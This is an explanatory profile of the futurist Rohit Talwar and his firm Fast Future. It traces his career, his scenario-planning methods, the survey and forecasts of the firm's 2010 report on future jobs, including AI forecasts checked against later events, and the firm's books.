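# Rohit Talwar: futurist and chief executive of Fast Future

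## Who is Rohit Talwar, and how did he become a futurist?

Rohit Talwar is a British futurist and the founder and chief executive of the London firm Fast Future. Futurists study and advise on how the future might develop. Talwar told the start-up news site TechRound that the firm sells keynote speeches, scenario planning, education, mentoring, research and consulting to businesses, investors, governments and charities. It also publishes books. Talwar now speaks mainly about AI. Before becoming a futurist, he earned a degree in electronics and computer science, did AI research at British Telecom for about two years and worked in management consulting for more than a decade.

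Futurists sell what is usually called foresight, the organised study of possible futures to inform decisions in the present. It often begins with horizon scanning, a systematic search for early signs of change, such as new technologies, that may matter later. The futurist uses those signs to build scenarios, which are detailed descriptions of possible futures used to test plans rather than to predict. An article by the University of Queensland's business school in Australia gives the example of a soft drink company that learns, 20 years from now, that one of its most popular products causes cancer. Horizon scanning might pick up the first worrying laboratory results. The company could then test its current plan against one scenario in which regulators ban the ingredient overnight and another in which the law stays the same but customers leave over a decade. This would show, for instance,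 whether it has a second product to rely on.

Futurists are often quick to deny that they predict anything, and this was the first thing they told the UQ Business School's interviewer. Talwar also "quickly dispels the myth that he can predict the future", according to Tony Poulos in *Ever wondered exactly what a futurist does*. Talwar gave his reasons on The Futurists' podcast about the profession, *The Human-Centered Future* (2022). Some futurists tell clients what will happen and what it will mean for them, and he thinks they are mostly wrong, because events never unfold exactly as expected and nobody can be sure of the second- or third-order effects. He sees the value in getting people to think flexibly about a range of scenarios.

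This position is reasonable but safe, because a set of scenarios is much harder to prove wrong than a forecast. The distinction between the two is also less clear in practice. Poulos credits Talwar with using data and trends to work out what is likely to happen to businesses that fail to adapt to digital technology, which is a conditional prediction.

### What clients pay for

Talwar estimated on The Futurists that about half of his clients hire him because they have heard him talk about the future elsewhere and want to bring some of that conversation into their own organisation. The harder part is making sure the organisation does not reject the ideas as too shocking.

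Talwar described a programme he was designing at the time. For six weeks before the main session, participants make short videos of changes they notice in the world. Once a week they also discuss a topic of their choice with colleagues, after no more than ten minutes of research. He reckons that by the time the main session starts, they have done most of their arguing about whether anything will change.

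In the session, participants combine trends and ask what becomes possible. Talwar's example combined AI that can interpret emotions with people who want a partner but are too awkward to look for one. Perhaps their AI systems could talk to each other, check that the two people are compatible and arrange the meeting without a dating app. Talwar stops participants from declaring that something "will" happen. They then test their existing strategy against the scenarios. With three scenarios for a market, a team would ask where its plan works and where it fails, and which actions make sense in all three and which in only one.

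Much of his advice concerns what happens after a session. He says no senior manager should walk in at the end and announce that it is time to get back to the real world. Participants should have to use something from the session in their jobs within 48 to 72 hours, with check-ins later. He also tells clients that doing nothing is a legitimate response if they believe their present course will work. One of his slides shows a six-lane running track, and the first option is to stay in your lane.

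Talwar roughly estimates that only about 10% of his work is helping people think about the future. The rest is helping them deal with the emotions of change and turn the ideas into something real. He said most people need examples of what other companies are already doing, and only about one in ten can grasp a distant possibility without them. He gave these estimates in conversation, but the job they describe has a lot in common with the management consulting he did first.

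### From AI research to consulting

Most of the available information about Talwar's early career comes from promotional biographies. Many are published by speaker agencies, which have an interest in selling his appearances. Speakers Associates' *Rohit Talwar* advertises him for £10,001 to £35,000 an appearance. The biographies repeat the same claims in nearly the same words, which suggests that Talwar or his firm supplied them. Their agreement on a job or a degree is therefore weaker confirmation than it would be if they were independent. The dates below are plausible and mostly consistent, but few have independent support.

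The fullest account of Talwar's background is *Rohit Talwar, MBA*, a profile from the Lifeboat Foundation, a non-profit concerned with the risks of new technology. The profile is carelessly written in places, misspelling both Andersen Consulting and Fast Future, but it covers his career in a continuous sequence. Talwar took a bachelor's degree in electronics and computer science at Keele University in 1984, then spent two years at British Telecom as a research consultant on AI research and development.

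It is unclear what Talwar worked on at British Telecom. Much applied AI in the mid-1980s consisted of expert systems, programs that followed rules drawn from human specialists, but neither the Lifeboat Foundation nor Speakers Associates connects him with these or any other particular project. The job does support the claim that he encountered AI professionally some three decades before it became a common topic at business conferences. But it lasted only two years, at the start of his career, and we can't tell from it how deep his technical experience went.

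He moved from British Telecom to Andersen Consulting (now Accenture), where he was a senior consultant until 1989. He started there in 1987, according to *Rohit Talwar*, a profile on me.sh. He then became business development director at BMS Bossard, a consultancy that advised large companies and governments on strategy and organisational change, and stayed until 1993. He received an MBA from London Business School in 1992, so he must have completed it while working there.

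One source from these years that does not depend on publicity is a 19-page article on business re-engineering, which Talwar published in the journal *Long Range Planning* in December 1993. Re-engineering was the management movement of the early 1990s that urged companies to redesign their work from scratch instead of improving it piece by piece. In *Business re-engineering*, Talwar (1993) argued that organisations in many industries were coming to see its potential for "discontinuous leaps in performance". He gave competition and the pace of change inside and outside the firm as reasons for a more fundamental approach to planning and designing business activity.

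The article shows that Talwar was publishing on strategy by his early thirties. It also has some continuity with his later work. He was already telling companies to redesign themselves because the world around them was changing quickly, and that change later became his main subject.

Also in 1993 he became chief executive of the Centre for Business Transformation, where he remained until 1999. His biographies contain little about the Centre's work. On the podcast The Futurists in 2022, Talwar recalled working with Yellow Pages, the business directory, "a good 30 years ago", when the discussion was about how to stop customers from using the internet. Thirty years earlier would be 1992, when hardly any customers were online, so the mid-1990s, during his time at the Centre, seem more likely. Shortly before the podcast, he had met another group of directory publishers, who wanted to know how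 to persuade customers that an online directory was better than a search engine. He said the mindset had not changed even though the technology had. He also acknowledged that the business was still very profitable, and that it is hard to take a warning seriously when things are going well.

### Fast Future and its relatives

Talwar founded Fast Future in 1999. He told TechRound that the firm grew out of excitement about the new millennium, and that he saw growing demand for good research and for help in cutting through a "sea of information" so that leaders could make sense of a fast-changing world. He was speaking more than 20 years later, in an interview that also served as publicity, but Companies House, the official register of British companies, supports the date. Its *Company Overview for FASTFUTURE VENTURES LIMITED (03860253)* gives 15 October 1999 as the date of incorporation and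 management consultancy as the line of business. Talwar was a director and the company secretary from the first day.

The difficulty is that several businesses with similar names followed, and the biographies do not agree about them.

The sources conflict most clearly over FastFuture Ventures. According to the Lifeboat Foundation, Talwar ran Fast Future Ventures from 2006 to 2017 as a special projects business that helped Chinese and Singaporean entrepreneurs develop their companies. But the only company of that name in the records above dates from 1999, and Companies House lists it as dissolved on 13 August 2013, with its last accounts running to October 2010. The register is more reliable on when a company existed. Talwar may have kept using the name for a particular kind of work after the company was dissolved, or the biography may be wrong. Given its date, FastFuture Ventures Limited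 was probably the original legal form of Fast Future and was later used for the work with Asian entrepreneurs.

Global Futures and Foresight was a separate think tank. The Lifeboat Foundation and me.sh both list Talwar as its joint chief executive for about a year, which me.sh dates to 2006–07. That fits with Companies House's *GLOBAL FUTURES AND FORESIGHT LIMITED*, which gives the company's incorporation date as 8 September 2006. An older biography from the agency London Speaker Bureau Asia calls Talwar the founder of both Fast Future and the think tank. The agency's page on another futurist, *David A Smith*, lists Smith as the think tank's chief executive and says he led it for 13 years. Both can be true if Talwar helped to start it and soon left. Either way, the think tank continued without him, so its later work is not his.

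This short spell elsewhere may also explain why me.sh says Talwar founded Fast Future in 1999 but has been its chief executive only since March 2008. The site also lists him as venture development director at Venturesphere.com from 2002 to 2004. He probably ran Fast Future alongside other posts for some years, then returned to it as his main occupation in March 2008 after leaving Global Futures and Foresight. The company register is consistent with this, since it shows no break in his directorship of FastFuture Ventures from 1999 onwards, but he could have been a director without working there full-time. me.sh is also a weak source that may have copied the date from an online CV. It remains unclear who ran Fast Future day to day before 2008 and how active it was.

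Fast Future Research and Fast Future Solutions are probably names for parts of the same business. The agency biography Saxton's *Rohit Talwar* calls him founder and chief executive of Fast Future Research, and credits it with studies of travel, migration, healthcare and, in a 2010 report, the jobs of the future. The name was still in use in the second half of 2015, when the World Governments Summit's *Rohit Talwar* introduced him as its chief executive. The Lifeboat Foundation's undated profile calls Talwar joint chief executive of Fast Future Solutions, without naming the other, and describes its work as public surveys and research for single clients or groups of clients. Other biographies attribute much the same work to Fast Future Research or simply Fast Future, so there is little reason to think these were three separate research organisations. It is unclear whether either name belonged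 to a registered company, or which company operated under the Fast Future name between the dissolution of FastFuture Ventures in 2013 and the spring of 2015.

The record is firmer from then on. Companies House's *Company Overview for FAST FUTURE PUBLISHING LIMITED (09484249)* gives the publishing company's incorporation date as 11 March 2015 and lists it as active, with a confirmation statement from March 2024. Its registered business includes management consultancy as well as books, so it could have handled more of Fast Future's work than publishing. Talwar is again director and secretary.

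Talwar gave his occupation as "Management Consultant" in the filings for the 1999 company and as "Futurist" in those for the 2015 one, but the change came well before 2015. According to the Lifeboat Foundation, he gave a keynote on the future of travel at a large Asian travel conference in October 2005, and *The Independent* profiled him as a futurist in January 2006. He seems to have become a futurist gradually in the years after he founded the firm, as his work shifted from managing change to speaking about it.

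### A place among other futurists

Talwar is also co-chair of the UK Node of the Millennium Project, according to the Project's own news item of 3 February 2025, *Talwar and Cordeiro Named Among the World's Top 30 Futurist Professionals*. Freie Universität Berlin's *The Millennium Project* describes the organisation as an independent non-profit think tank that has connected futurists around the world since 1996. Its members include scholars, business planners and policy makers, and it works through national and regional groups called nodes.

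Later in 2025 the UK Node and Fast Future invited the public to three separately booked sessions in London, arranged at short notice around a visit by Jerome Glenn, the Project's founder and executive director. The Millennium Project again named Talwar as co-chair, and he was to run the sessions with Glenn. The role is better evidence of his standing among other futurists than an agency profile, because it comes from an international body in his field. Fast Future's part in hosting the sessions also shows how closely his voluntary and commercial work can overlap.

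## How did Fast Future study the future, and how well did its forecasts hold up?

To study the future, Fast Future mostly collected other people's forecasts, worked out what they might mean for a client and asked a large network of contacts for their views. The best-documented example is *The shape of jobs to come* (Talwar and Hancock, 2010), a report on the jobs that science and technology might create between 2010 and 2030. Tim Hancock, a principal researcher at Fast Future, led the research, and Talwar was the lead author. The report listed 110 possible jobs, described 20 in detail and included a timeline of more than 100 scientific and technical developments. Enough of the dates have passed to check how well the forecasts held up.

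The client was "Science: So what? So everything", a British campaign to raise public interest in science and engineering, with funding from the Department for Business, Innovation and Skills. The report was therefore partly a recruiting document, and Talwar and Hancock hoped it would encourage children and young people to explore coming developments and imagine the jobs these might create. They had little reason to dwell on the jobs that technology might destroy, and they declined to pass judgement on contentious subjects such as genetically modified food.

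### From other people's forecasts to 20 jobs

Talwar and Hancock began with horizon scanning, relying mostly on scans that others had already done. They drew heavily on the Delta Scan and the Sigma Scan, two collections of possible developments published by the British government's Horizon Scanning Centre. They also used a technology timeline from BT (the former British Telecom, where Talwar had started his career), MIT's *Technology Review* and TechCast, an American service that pools expert forecasts.

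TechCast used an improved version of the Delphi method, in which experts typically give separate estimates, see the group's answers and then revise their own. William Halal, who ran the service, reported 100 experts in *Forecasting the technology revolution* (2007). The number had grown to 130 by Davies and Halal's *Strategic Technology and Social Forecasts* (2015).

Borrowing was sensible for a short, popular report, but it meant that a government-funded campaign was paying for a summary of scans the government had already published. Fast Future's own contribution was to choose from those scans and imagine the consequences.

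The long list of jobs came from desk research and suggestions. Body Part Maker came from a CBS News story, for example, and Memory Augmentation Surgeon from the columnist Ade McCormack. Some of the 110 occupations already existed, such as wind farmer and data miner. Others were much further from reality, including teleportation specialist and a robot counsellor who would treat neuroses that robots had picked up from their owners. Talwar and Hancock did not rank the jobs by likelihood.

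Two of the futurists they invited to comment pointed out problems with lists like this. Ann Feeney wrote that inventing future job titles is in some ways straightforward, because one can take a need such as water shortages and attach a promising technology or an advisory role to it. One of her examples was a "certified grey-water redistribution plumber". Adam Gordon asked whether anyone would pay for the work, and dismissed merely imagining a useful job as "mental bubble gum". The 20 profiles do little to answer Gordon's question, since they don't estimate how many people might do each job.

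Before choosing the 20 jobs, Talwar and Hancock sent an initial ten to members of the Association of Professional Futurists and to Fast Future's own network, which they said had more than 20,000 people. They used the replies to expand the long list, then agreed a representative selection with the client. Each profile has a short description, a date by which the job might become a recognised profession and an imagined working day.

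The descriptions of working days are the most useful part of the report because they show the problems someone in each job would have to solve. For instance, the Virtual Lawyer might have to work out which country should prosecute a British passenger who attacks computers in Luxembourg while flying over Bulgaria on an Australian airline's flight from Paris to Singapore.

The published dates do not quite fit this sequence. Talwar and Hancock said the project ran from mid-August to early October 2009, but the survey about the 20 jobs was open from 12 to 21 August. Either much of the earlier work took place before the stated start, or the steps overlapped more than their description suggests.

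### What the survey measured

The online survey drew 486 responses from 58 countries. On most questions respondents chose three of the 20 jobs, so random choices would have given each job about 15% of respondents. The leading answers were well above that.

| Question | Leading answer | Share choosing it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Most popular career | Old Age Wellness Manager | 41% |
| Least popular career | Quarantine Enforcer | 50% |
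| Most new jobs | Old Age Wellness Manager | 48% |
| Greatest environmental benefit | Climate Change Reversal Specialist | 71% |
| Greatest benefit to health | Old Age Wellness Manager | 69% |
| Greatest benefit to developing economies | Pharmer (of genetically engineered crops and livestock) | 54% |
| Best paid | Nano-Medic | 45% |
| Most aspirational | Space Pilots, Architects and Tour Guides | 48% |

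When respondents guessed which three jobs would be popular, 41% included the Old Age Wellness Manager, a specialist who would coordinate medical care, housing, fitness and finances for older people. This does not mean that 41% wanted the job. Talwar and Hancock came closer to asking about preferences in an open question on which job people would most like to see materialise. The Old Age Wellness Manager came first again, but with only 12% of 227 responses.

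Older respondents were also more likely to expect it to be a popular career (49% of those aged 51 to 60, against 24% of those aged 21 to 30). This matters because the campaign was aimed at young people, but 60% of the respondents were between 41 and 60.

A more basic weakness of the sample is that Fast Future recruited respondents through its own network, social networks such as LinkedIn and other futurists' mailing lists. Consultants and other professional-services workers were the largest occupational group, and 65% of respondents were men. The survey shows what people already interested in the future thought, but it is weak evidence of public opinion in any country.

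Responses were also spread unevenly across the 58 countries. The United States and the United Kingdom supplied just over half, 27 countries supplied one each, and China supplied two. Talwar and Hancock nevertheless compared continents, reporting for example that 77% of South Americans saw Alternative Vehicle Developers as good for innovation and growth. Their country list contains only nine South Americans, or 13 people if Guatemala and the Caribbean count, so one different answer would shift the result by about eight percentage points or more.

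Nine futurists and other specialists commented on the findings. Eight of them had promoted the survey, and the ninth, Ian Pearson, had co-written the BT timeline that supplied some of the dates. Their comments are often thoughtful, but they are not an outside review.

Climate Change Reversal Specialist appears among both the five most wanted and the five least wanted jobs, with 8% of responses each time. Talwar and Hancock took this as a sign of how polarising climate change is. They may be right, but each 8% was only about 18 people. The job also combined very different tasks, and someone could easily favour restoring rainforests but fear putting iron filings in the sea or erecting giant umbrellas to deflect sunlight.

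The question about unwanted jobs was ambiguous in another way. One respondent objected to the Quarantine Enforcer because a future that needed one would be unpleasant. This respondent was objecting to epidemics, and might still want good enforcers if an epidemic came.

### How the timeline held up

Talwar and Hancock said their timeline showed the earliest point at which each development might reach maturity. By that standard, a date is wrong only if the development matures sooner. This is a very forgiving test, and many of the original forecasters did not mean their dates that way. TechCast estimated when a technology would enter mainstream use, in one case defined as 30% adoption, and some of its dates came with a margin of error of two, five or eight years either way. Other dates were company plans. Talwar and Hancock usually kept the source's date and used their own judgement where sources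 conflicted.

The fairest way to judge these forecasts is to ask whether each development was mature around the stated date. It is also fairest to blame a long delay mainly on the original source, though Fast Future chose which forecasts to repeat.

Some of the timeline's clearest misses began as companies' plans. Pacific Biosciences, an American maker of DNA sequencing machines, intended to build a chip that could read a person's entire DNA in 30 minutes for less than $1,000, and the timeline placed this in 2013–15. A rival's machines did bring the price down to roughly $1,000 in that period, but the fastest demonstrations still took around four hours in 2025. The timeline also listed Virgin Galactic's first tourist flight under 2011, but the company did not carry its first space tourists until 2023.

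General Motors planned to have driverless cars on the road by 2018, and TechCast agreed with that date. GM's subsidiary Cruise began charging for driverless rides in San Francisco in 2022 but lost its Californian permits in 2023, and GM stopped funding its robotaxis in 2024. TechCast's forecast was more accurate than GM's plan, since Waymo, Google's sister company, opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020.

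Online shopping grew much less than the timeline's forecast, which was a rise from about 10% of British retail sales to 40% by 2020. The share for 2020 was about 28%, even though the pandemic closed many shops for months. It briefly passed a third during the lockdown of early 2021 and was a little over a quarter in 2025.

The entry for peak oil, the point at which world oil extraction reaches its maximum, was also wrong. Its date of 2020 came from a warning by Fatih Birol, then chief economist of the International Energy Agency. Production fell in 2020 because the pandemic cut demand, but world supply later rose above its pre-pandemic level.

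Forecasts about technology already on sale did better. The timeline has smartphone sales passing 700 million in 2012, which was about right, but it puts smartphones at 65% of all handsets sold. The real share was about 40%, because people were still buying far more ordinary phones than the forecaster expected. TechCast's date of 2019 for routine teleworking was very good. The 2020 lockdowns showed that the technology was ready for a large share of office jobs, though not for "most jobs" of every kind.

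### The AI forecasts

AI was a small part of the report. It had a heading of its own in the timeline, with only three entries, but related forecasts appear under computing, the internet and robotics. The main ones were:

| Development | Date | Source |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People converse with computers instead of using a keyboard and mouse | 2012, give or take two years | TechCast |
| The web understands spoken questions and gives focused answers | 2013, give or take two years | TechCast |
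| People start to notice AI as a cause of redundancy | 2013–17 | BT |
| Machine knowledge exceeds human knowledge | 2016–20 | BT |
| AI helps to allocate aircraft, ships and vehicles | 2020–30 | Sigma Scan |
| AI does routine mental work | 2023 | TechCast |
| Robots learn, make complex decisions and reprogram themselves | 2024 | TechCast |
| The first ultra-intelligent machine appears | 2045 | Ray Kurzweil, an American futurist |

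The 2012 forecast was half right. Talwar and Hancock mentioned a start-up called Siri that was developing a virtual personal assistant. Apple bought it in 2010 and put it on the iPhone in 2011, so people could talk to a computer by the forecast date. But TechCast also expected such assistants to serve as "secretaries, tutors, salespeople, and almost all other routine work roles". The early Siri could set an alarm or send a text message. Assistants that could plausibly tutor a student or do a secretary's work came about a decade later, after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. The forecast for the web was also about half right, since search engines could answer simple spoken questions by 2013 but could not reliably combine information from many pages into an answer.

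TechCast's date of 2023 for AI that could do routine mental work was the best of the AI forecasts. TechCast described such AI as "good enough to replace people". By that year, AI systems were drafting documents, writing computer code and answering customers' questions. They made many mistakes and did not replace most of the people who did such work, but 2023 is hard to fault as the earliest point of maturity.

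BT's forecast about redundancy was too early. Economists discussed automation between 2013 and 2017, but AI became a common explanation for job losses only after 2022, and the evidence about its effect on employment was still mixed in 2026. The forecast also fits poorly in a report about new careers, and Talwar and Hancock included it in an appendix without changing their optimistic conclusions. But Stephen Millett, one of their invited commentators, argued that automation would be the main influence on employment and would affect highly skilled workers and managers, though he expected people to keep an advantage in personal services.

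Kurzweil's date for an ultra-intelligent machine is still far off, but several AI forecasters now expect one sooner. If they are right, his forecast will fail even the report's forgiving test.

### When the jobs were supposed to arrive

The dates for the 20 jobs are a better test of Fast Future, because they appear to be its own assessments. Talwar and Hancock set a reasonably clear standard for when a job had emerged. People had to accept it as a recognised profession, for example one with its own association or a section within an existing body. They expected 18 of the 20 to emerge by 2025. Seven of those were dated 2010, the year of publication, so they were closer to descriptions of the present than to forecasts.

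Most of the 18 have not become separate professions. Many people now develop electric vehicles, but they are mainly automotive, battery and software engineers. Vertical farms, which grow food indoors in stacked layers, exist and employ people. Talwar and Hancock expected them to emerge by 2015, but the business has proved difficult. Of the American companies, AeroFarms filed for bankruptcy in 2023 and Bowery closed in 2024. Narrowcasters were supposed to tailor media to individual tastes, but recommendation software does nearly all of that work, as Talwar and Hancock had said it might in the mass market. The general mistake was to assume that a new task would produce a new profession, when existing workers or software could take it on.

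Talwar and Hancock gave 2030 as the date for the Quarantine Enforcer, a guard who would check papers and turn away relatives during the spread of a fast-moving virus for which few countries were prepared. Police, soldiers and private security guards were doing this work in many countries in 2020, ten years earlier than forecast, though no lasting profession followed. It was the job that respondents liked least, but it turned out to be one of the most relevant. A government that had taken the profile seriously as a scenario would have gained more from it than from the date.

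Talwar and Hancock said that developing scenarios was beyond the study's scope and instead listed likely features of a single "central" future for 2030. These included a British population of 68 million, which the country passed in 2023.

### Studies for associations and the travel industry

Talwar and Hancock organised the 110 jobs under ten "patterns of change" reused from an earlier project for the American Society of Association Executives (ASAE), whose members run trade and professional bodies. The patterns include demographic shifts, economic turbulence, the spread of electronic media and pressure on natural resources. They are broad enough to fit almost any subject, and Talwar and Hancock acknowledged that each job could go under more than one. None of the ten is specifically about AI, which came under science and technology.

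The ASAE project produced a book, *Designing Your Future*, in August 2008. A blog post about it, *10 trends that will significantly impact associations* (2008), describes an analysis of 50 trends and ten strategic challenges, each with a case study and questions for an association's staff and board. The challenges differ from the ten patterns and are more practical. They include where an association's money will come from and who its customers will be. The tenth challenge was to make scanning and scenario planning a regular part of an association's work, which is reasonable advice but also what Fast Future sells.

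Association executives may have helped to choose the trends. *62 Trends that Impact the Future of Associations* (2008) reports that in April 2008 participants in an ASAE programme ranked 149 trends, cut them to 62 and met to discuss the implications. The sponsor and timing suggest a link with the book, but this is not certain.

Fast Future used similar methods for the travel and events industries. *Hotels 2020*, a 2010 study for the travel technology company Amadeus, combined research on trends with a survey of travellers. It argued that hotels would rely less on market segments and would let each guest choose a personal package of room features and services. *Convention 2020* looked at how conferences and other business events might change over the same decade. Hotels have moved in the direction the Amadeus study forecast, but more slowly. Guests can now choose more of the details, but most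 hotels still sell rooms by type.

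## What did Fast Future publish, and who wrote the books?

Fast Future published at least seven books, and probably eight, between 2015 and 2021. Nearly all are collections of short pieces. Some have dozens of outside contributors, while at least one was written entirely by the firm's small team. Talwar edited the books with colleagues who also worked on Fast Future's research. The firm announced several more books that do not seem to have come out.

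### The publishing model

Talwar set up Fast Future Publishing in 2015, shortly before its first book. In its launch statement, reposted on Live Forever Club's *Fast Future*, the company promised a regular series for business and general readers, with work by established and emerging futurists from around the world. It would sell printed books from its own website instead of through the usual trade channels, and share the profits with the authors and the core team. Each book would take four months from idea to publication, and 10% of the profits from the first would fund scholarships for foresight courses.

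Selling directly and sharing profits go well together, because the publisher keeps the money that a bookseller would otherwise take, and contributors who expect a share have a reason to promote the book. Contributors also take on some of the risk, since they receive no share if the book makes no profit. In a later call for a book on education, republished in Foresight For Development's *Call for Contributors*, Fast Future gave preference to people with the strongest proposals and "the most energy to support the promotion of the book".

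The first book came close to the four-month target, taking 19 weeks according to Fast Future Publishing's press release *60 Futurists Talk 'The Future of Business'*. The book came out in late May or June 2015, so work on it must have begun before the publishing company legally existed.

It is much less clear whether Fast Future awarded any scholarships. The same press release repeated the promise, this time as 10% of net profits, and Talwar said he wanted the book to leave a legacy of trained futurists around the world. But the company does not seem to have announced any awards, and its press sheets for the 2020 and 2021 books do not mention the fund. It may have had little to give away, because a new publisher's first book could easily make no net profit.

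In March 2022 Fast Future was giving up its warehouse stocks in Britain and the United States and leaving sales and delivery to other platforms, which were cheaper and faster for most customers. In the Millennium Project's *Free Foresight Books for Good Causes* (2022), it offered to donate the remaining copies to schools, charities and similar organisations that would pay for shipping. It preferred requests for 50 or more books, so it probably had many left.

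### The books in order

| Book | Date | Authors and editors | Form |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *The Future of Business* | 2015 | Editors: Talwar, Steve Wells and April Koury | 60 chapters by outside contributors and colleagues |
| *Technology vs. Humanity* | 2016 | Author: Gerd Leonhard. Editors: Talwar, Wells and Koury | Single-author book |
| *Beyond Genuine Stupidity* | 2017 | Authors: Talwar, Wells, Alexandra Whittington, Koury and Maria Romero. Editors: Talwar and Romero | 26 short articles |
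| *The Future Reinvented* | 2017 or 2018 | Talwar, Wells, Whittington and Romero all contributed | Short articles |
| *A Very Human Future* | 2018 | Talwar, Wells and Whittington all contributed | Short articles |
| *Opportunity at the Edge* | Uncertain, probably 2018–20 | Editors include Talwar and Wells | Uncertain |
| *Aftershocks and Opportunities* | June 2020 | Editors: Talwar, Wells and Whittington | 28 scenarios by 25 contributors |
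| *Aftershocks and Opportunities 2* | September 2021 | Editors: Talwar, Wells and Whittington | 40 chapters by 37 authors |

Talwar, Wells and Koury (2015) gathered contributors from 21 countries for *The Future of Business*, the first book and, at 578 pages, the largest. The aim was to show how social, economic and technological changes might alter business over the next two decades. The subjects ranged from 3D printing and blockchain to changes to the human brain and a "Star Trek economy", in which technology makes goods so plentiful that people no longer have to work for them.

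Gerd Leonhard, another professional futurist, wrote *Technology vs. Humanity*, which warns against handing too much of human life to large technology companies. He announced it in *My new book "Technology vs Humanity" is now available for pre-reading* (2016) after 18 months of what he called intense writing. Fast Future published its edition in September 2016, and Leonhard's own firm, the Futures Agency, published a later one in May 2019. Leonhard's *Technology versus Humanity* page now advertises the book in ten languages. It may well be the most widely read book that Fast Future helped to produce, though Fast Future had little to do with much of its later publication.

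In 2017 the firm turned to shorter books, in a series it called Fast Future. The publisher describes them in Hoopla's *Fast Future Book*, a digital library listing, as deliberately quick reads that bring people up to date on an issue and its possible effects. The first was *Beyond Genuine Stupidity*, on how AI might serve people. Its front matter, on Perlego, names five authors, all from Fast Future. Three of its eleven articles on particular industries concern the law, including an imagined day in the life of a legal project manager in June 2020, a device Fast Future had also used in its 2010 report on future jobs.

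*The Future Reinvented* covered changes in daily life, industry and business, with scenes of people working beside robots or using physical enhancements to become smarter or stronger. The 2017 front matter lists a forthcoming book, *Future Transformations*, with the same subtitle, so *The Future Reinvented* was almost certainly that book under a new name. *A Very Human Future* completed the series with chapters on how technology might serve people in cities, schools and government. VoiceAmerica's *Alexandra Whittington* dates the book to 2018.

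The Lifeboat Foundation and the agency profile Inspirational Speakers' *Steve Wells* both list *Opportunity at the Edge: Change, Challenge, and Transformation on the Path to 2025* as a published book. The agency's list seems to run from newest to oldest, with this book between *A Very Human Future* and the first pandemic volume. But in 2021 Fast Future's publicity credited Talwar with publishing six books since 2015, which is correct only if the count excludes *Opportunity at the Edge* or another of the earlier books. The book may have had a limited release.

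### How the pandemic books were made

When the pandemic began, Talwar expected attention to turn from the emergency to the world that might follow. He asked futurists in his networks for chapters, and an open invitation appeared on other sites, including Foresight For Development, which posted it as *Call for Chapters*. The call argued that decisions made in a crisis could create new problems later, and that thinking about possible futures might help avoid them.

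Fast Future received 115 submissions, which Talwar said in Fast Future Publishing's *Author PR Sheet* was three times as many as he had expected. Contributors had very little time at each stage, and outside partners helped with copy-editing, printing and publicity. Fast Future finished the first volume in under ten weeks and released it on 2 June 2020, so work started no earlier than the last week of March, when Britain was entering its first lockdown. Talwar and his colleagues had also suddenly lost their in-person speaking work.

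The first volume looked ahead from the next few months to 2035. According to Fast Future Publishing's *Single Page PR*, the book's ideas included a "quarantine month" twice a year to practise for the next pandemic, digital replicas of people to help control a virus, and richer countries "adopting" poorer ones that were deep in debt. Most contributors were optimistic and saw the crisis as a rare chance to change society for the better.

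Talwar held back some of the material for a second volume, which appeared on 28 September 2021. Its subjects included the crypto economy, relations between China and the United States, retirement and food production. Fast Future's *Single Page PR* gives it 40 chapters, while Talwar told TechRound that it contained 42 perspectives. If every chapter in the two books came from the original submissions, Fast Future published about 60% of what it received. The share may be lower, since authors could have joined during the 15 months between the volumes.

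The long gap also gave the editors a chance to look back. The second volume's introduction calls the ideas and scenarios in the first "as valid today as they were then". But vaccines had arrived and many governments had changed their policies since June 2020, so some of the scenarios must have become more likely and others less so. Readers would have learned more if the introduction had identified which ones.

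### The regular collaborators

Steve Wells was Fast Future's chief operating officer from 2015 to 2020 and worked on all the books. He came to futures work from a career of more than 28 years at the drug company Pfizer, where he started as an accounts clerk in 1978 and eventually helped senior managers with strategic planning, according to Lifeboat Foundation's *Steve Wells*. He founded his own business, Informing Choices, in 2007 and now runs it, while remaining an associate consultant with Fast Future Publishing. In *Welcome to Informing Choices* (2021), Wells offered keynote speeches, executive education and horizon scanning, much the same services as Fast Future.

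Alexandra Whittington was Fast Future's foresight director and specialised in scenarios. She had a master's degree in foresight from the University of Houston and had taught there since 2009. She contributed to *The Future of Business* and later co-edited both pandemic volumes. She now works as a futurist on the Future of Business team at Tata Consultancy Services, a technology company, according to Thinkers360's *Alexandra Whittington*.

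April Koury, the publishing director, co-edited the first two books and co-wrote *Beyond Genuine Stupidity*. She had earlier worked on Fast Future's research into travel, emerging economies and the media. She is not among the editors of the pandemic books, and it is unclear what she does now.

Maria Romero joined Fast Future as a futurist and researcher, and edited *Beyond Genuine Stupidity* with Talwar. Like Whittington, she has a master's degree in foresight from Houston. She also researched the future of work for NASA's Langley Research Center. She is now called Maria Crabtree and directs strategic foresight projects at KnowledgeWorks, an American education non-profit. The KnowledgeWorks page *Maria Crabtree* describes her work, which includes a board game about the future of learning.

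The later careers of Wells, Whittington and Crabtree suggest that people seriously committed to the field wrote Fast Future's books. They also show how much the firm has changed since 2017, when all five people who wrote *Beyond Genuine Stupidity* were on its team.

### Announced books that seem not to have appeared

*50:50: Scenarios for the Next 50 Years* has been delayed the longest. Fast Future listed it as forthcoming in 2017, with Talwar, Wells, Whittington and Koury as editors. Four years later it was still the firm's next book. By then 50 authors had written their scenarios, on subjects from relationships to spirituality at work, and Talwar told TechRound to expect publication in early 2022. There is no sign that it came out. A biography from the London Speaker Bureau calls the book "completed", which could refer to the manuscript.

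The same biography also lists *Unleashing Human Potential: The Future of AI in Business* as completed. Fast Future announced the book in 2017, and the podcast The Possibility Club still described it as forthcoming in October 2018. Crabtree's KnowledgeWorks profile, which mentions talks she gave in 2023, lists it as "upcoming". It was probably never published, at least under that title.

Talwar's Lifeboat Foundation profile lists another forthcoming book, *The Future of AI: Pathways to Artificial General Intelligence*. Artificial general intelligence means AI able to do most intellectual tasks at least as well as people. The book may have replaced *Unleashing Human Potential*, which the profile does not list, but it does not seem to have come out either. *Beyond Genuine Stupidity* therefore remains the only book on Fast Future's list devoted entirely to AI, and it came out five years before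 ChatGPT.

Fast Future also sought chapters for the book on education and for *The Next Five Years*, about the future of work. Neither title is on Wells's list of the seven books he co-edited. Proposals for *The Next Five Years* were due in October 2018, so some of the material could have gone into *Opportunity at the Edge*, which has a similar horizon of 2025, but this is a guess.

### Speed and range against depth

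The first pandemic book is the strongest case for Fast Future's format. A conventional publisher often takes a year or more to publish a book, and by then many of the decisions the contributors wanted to influence would have been made. The open call also brought in people from several continents whom a small London firm could not have employed. For a reader who wants to question their assumptions, 28 scenarios from 25 people may be more useful than one person's carefully argued view.

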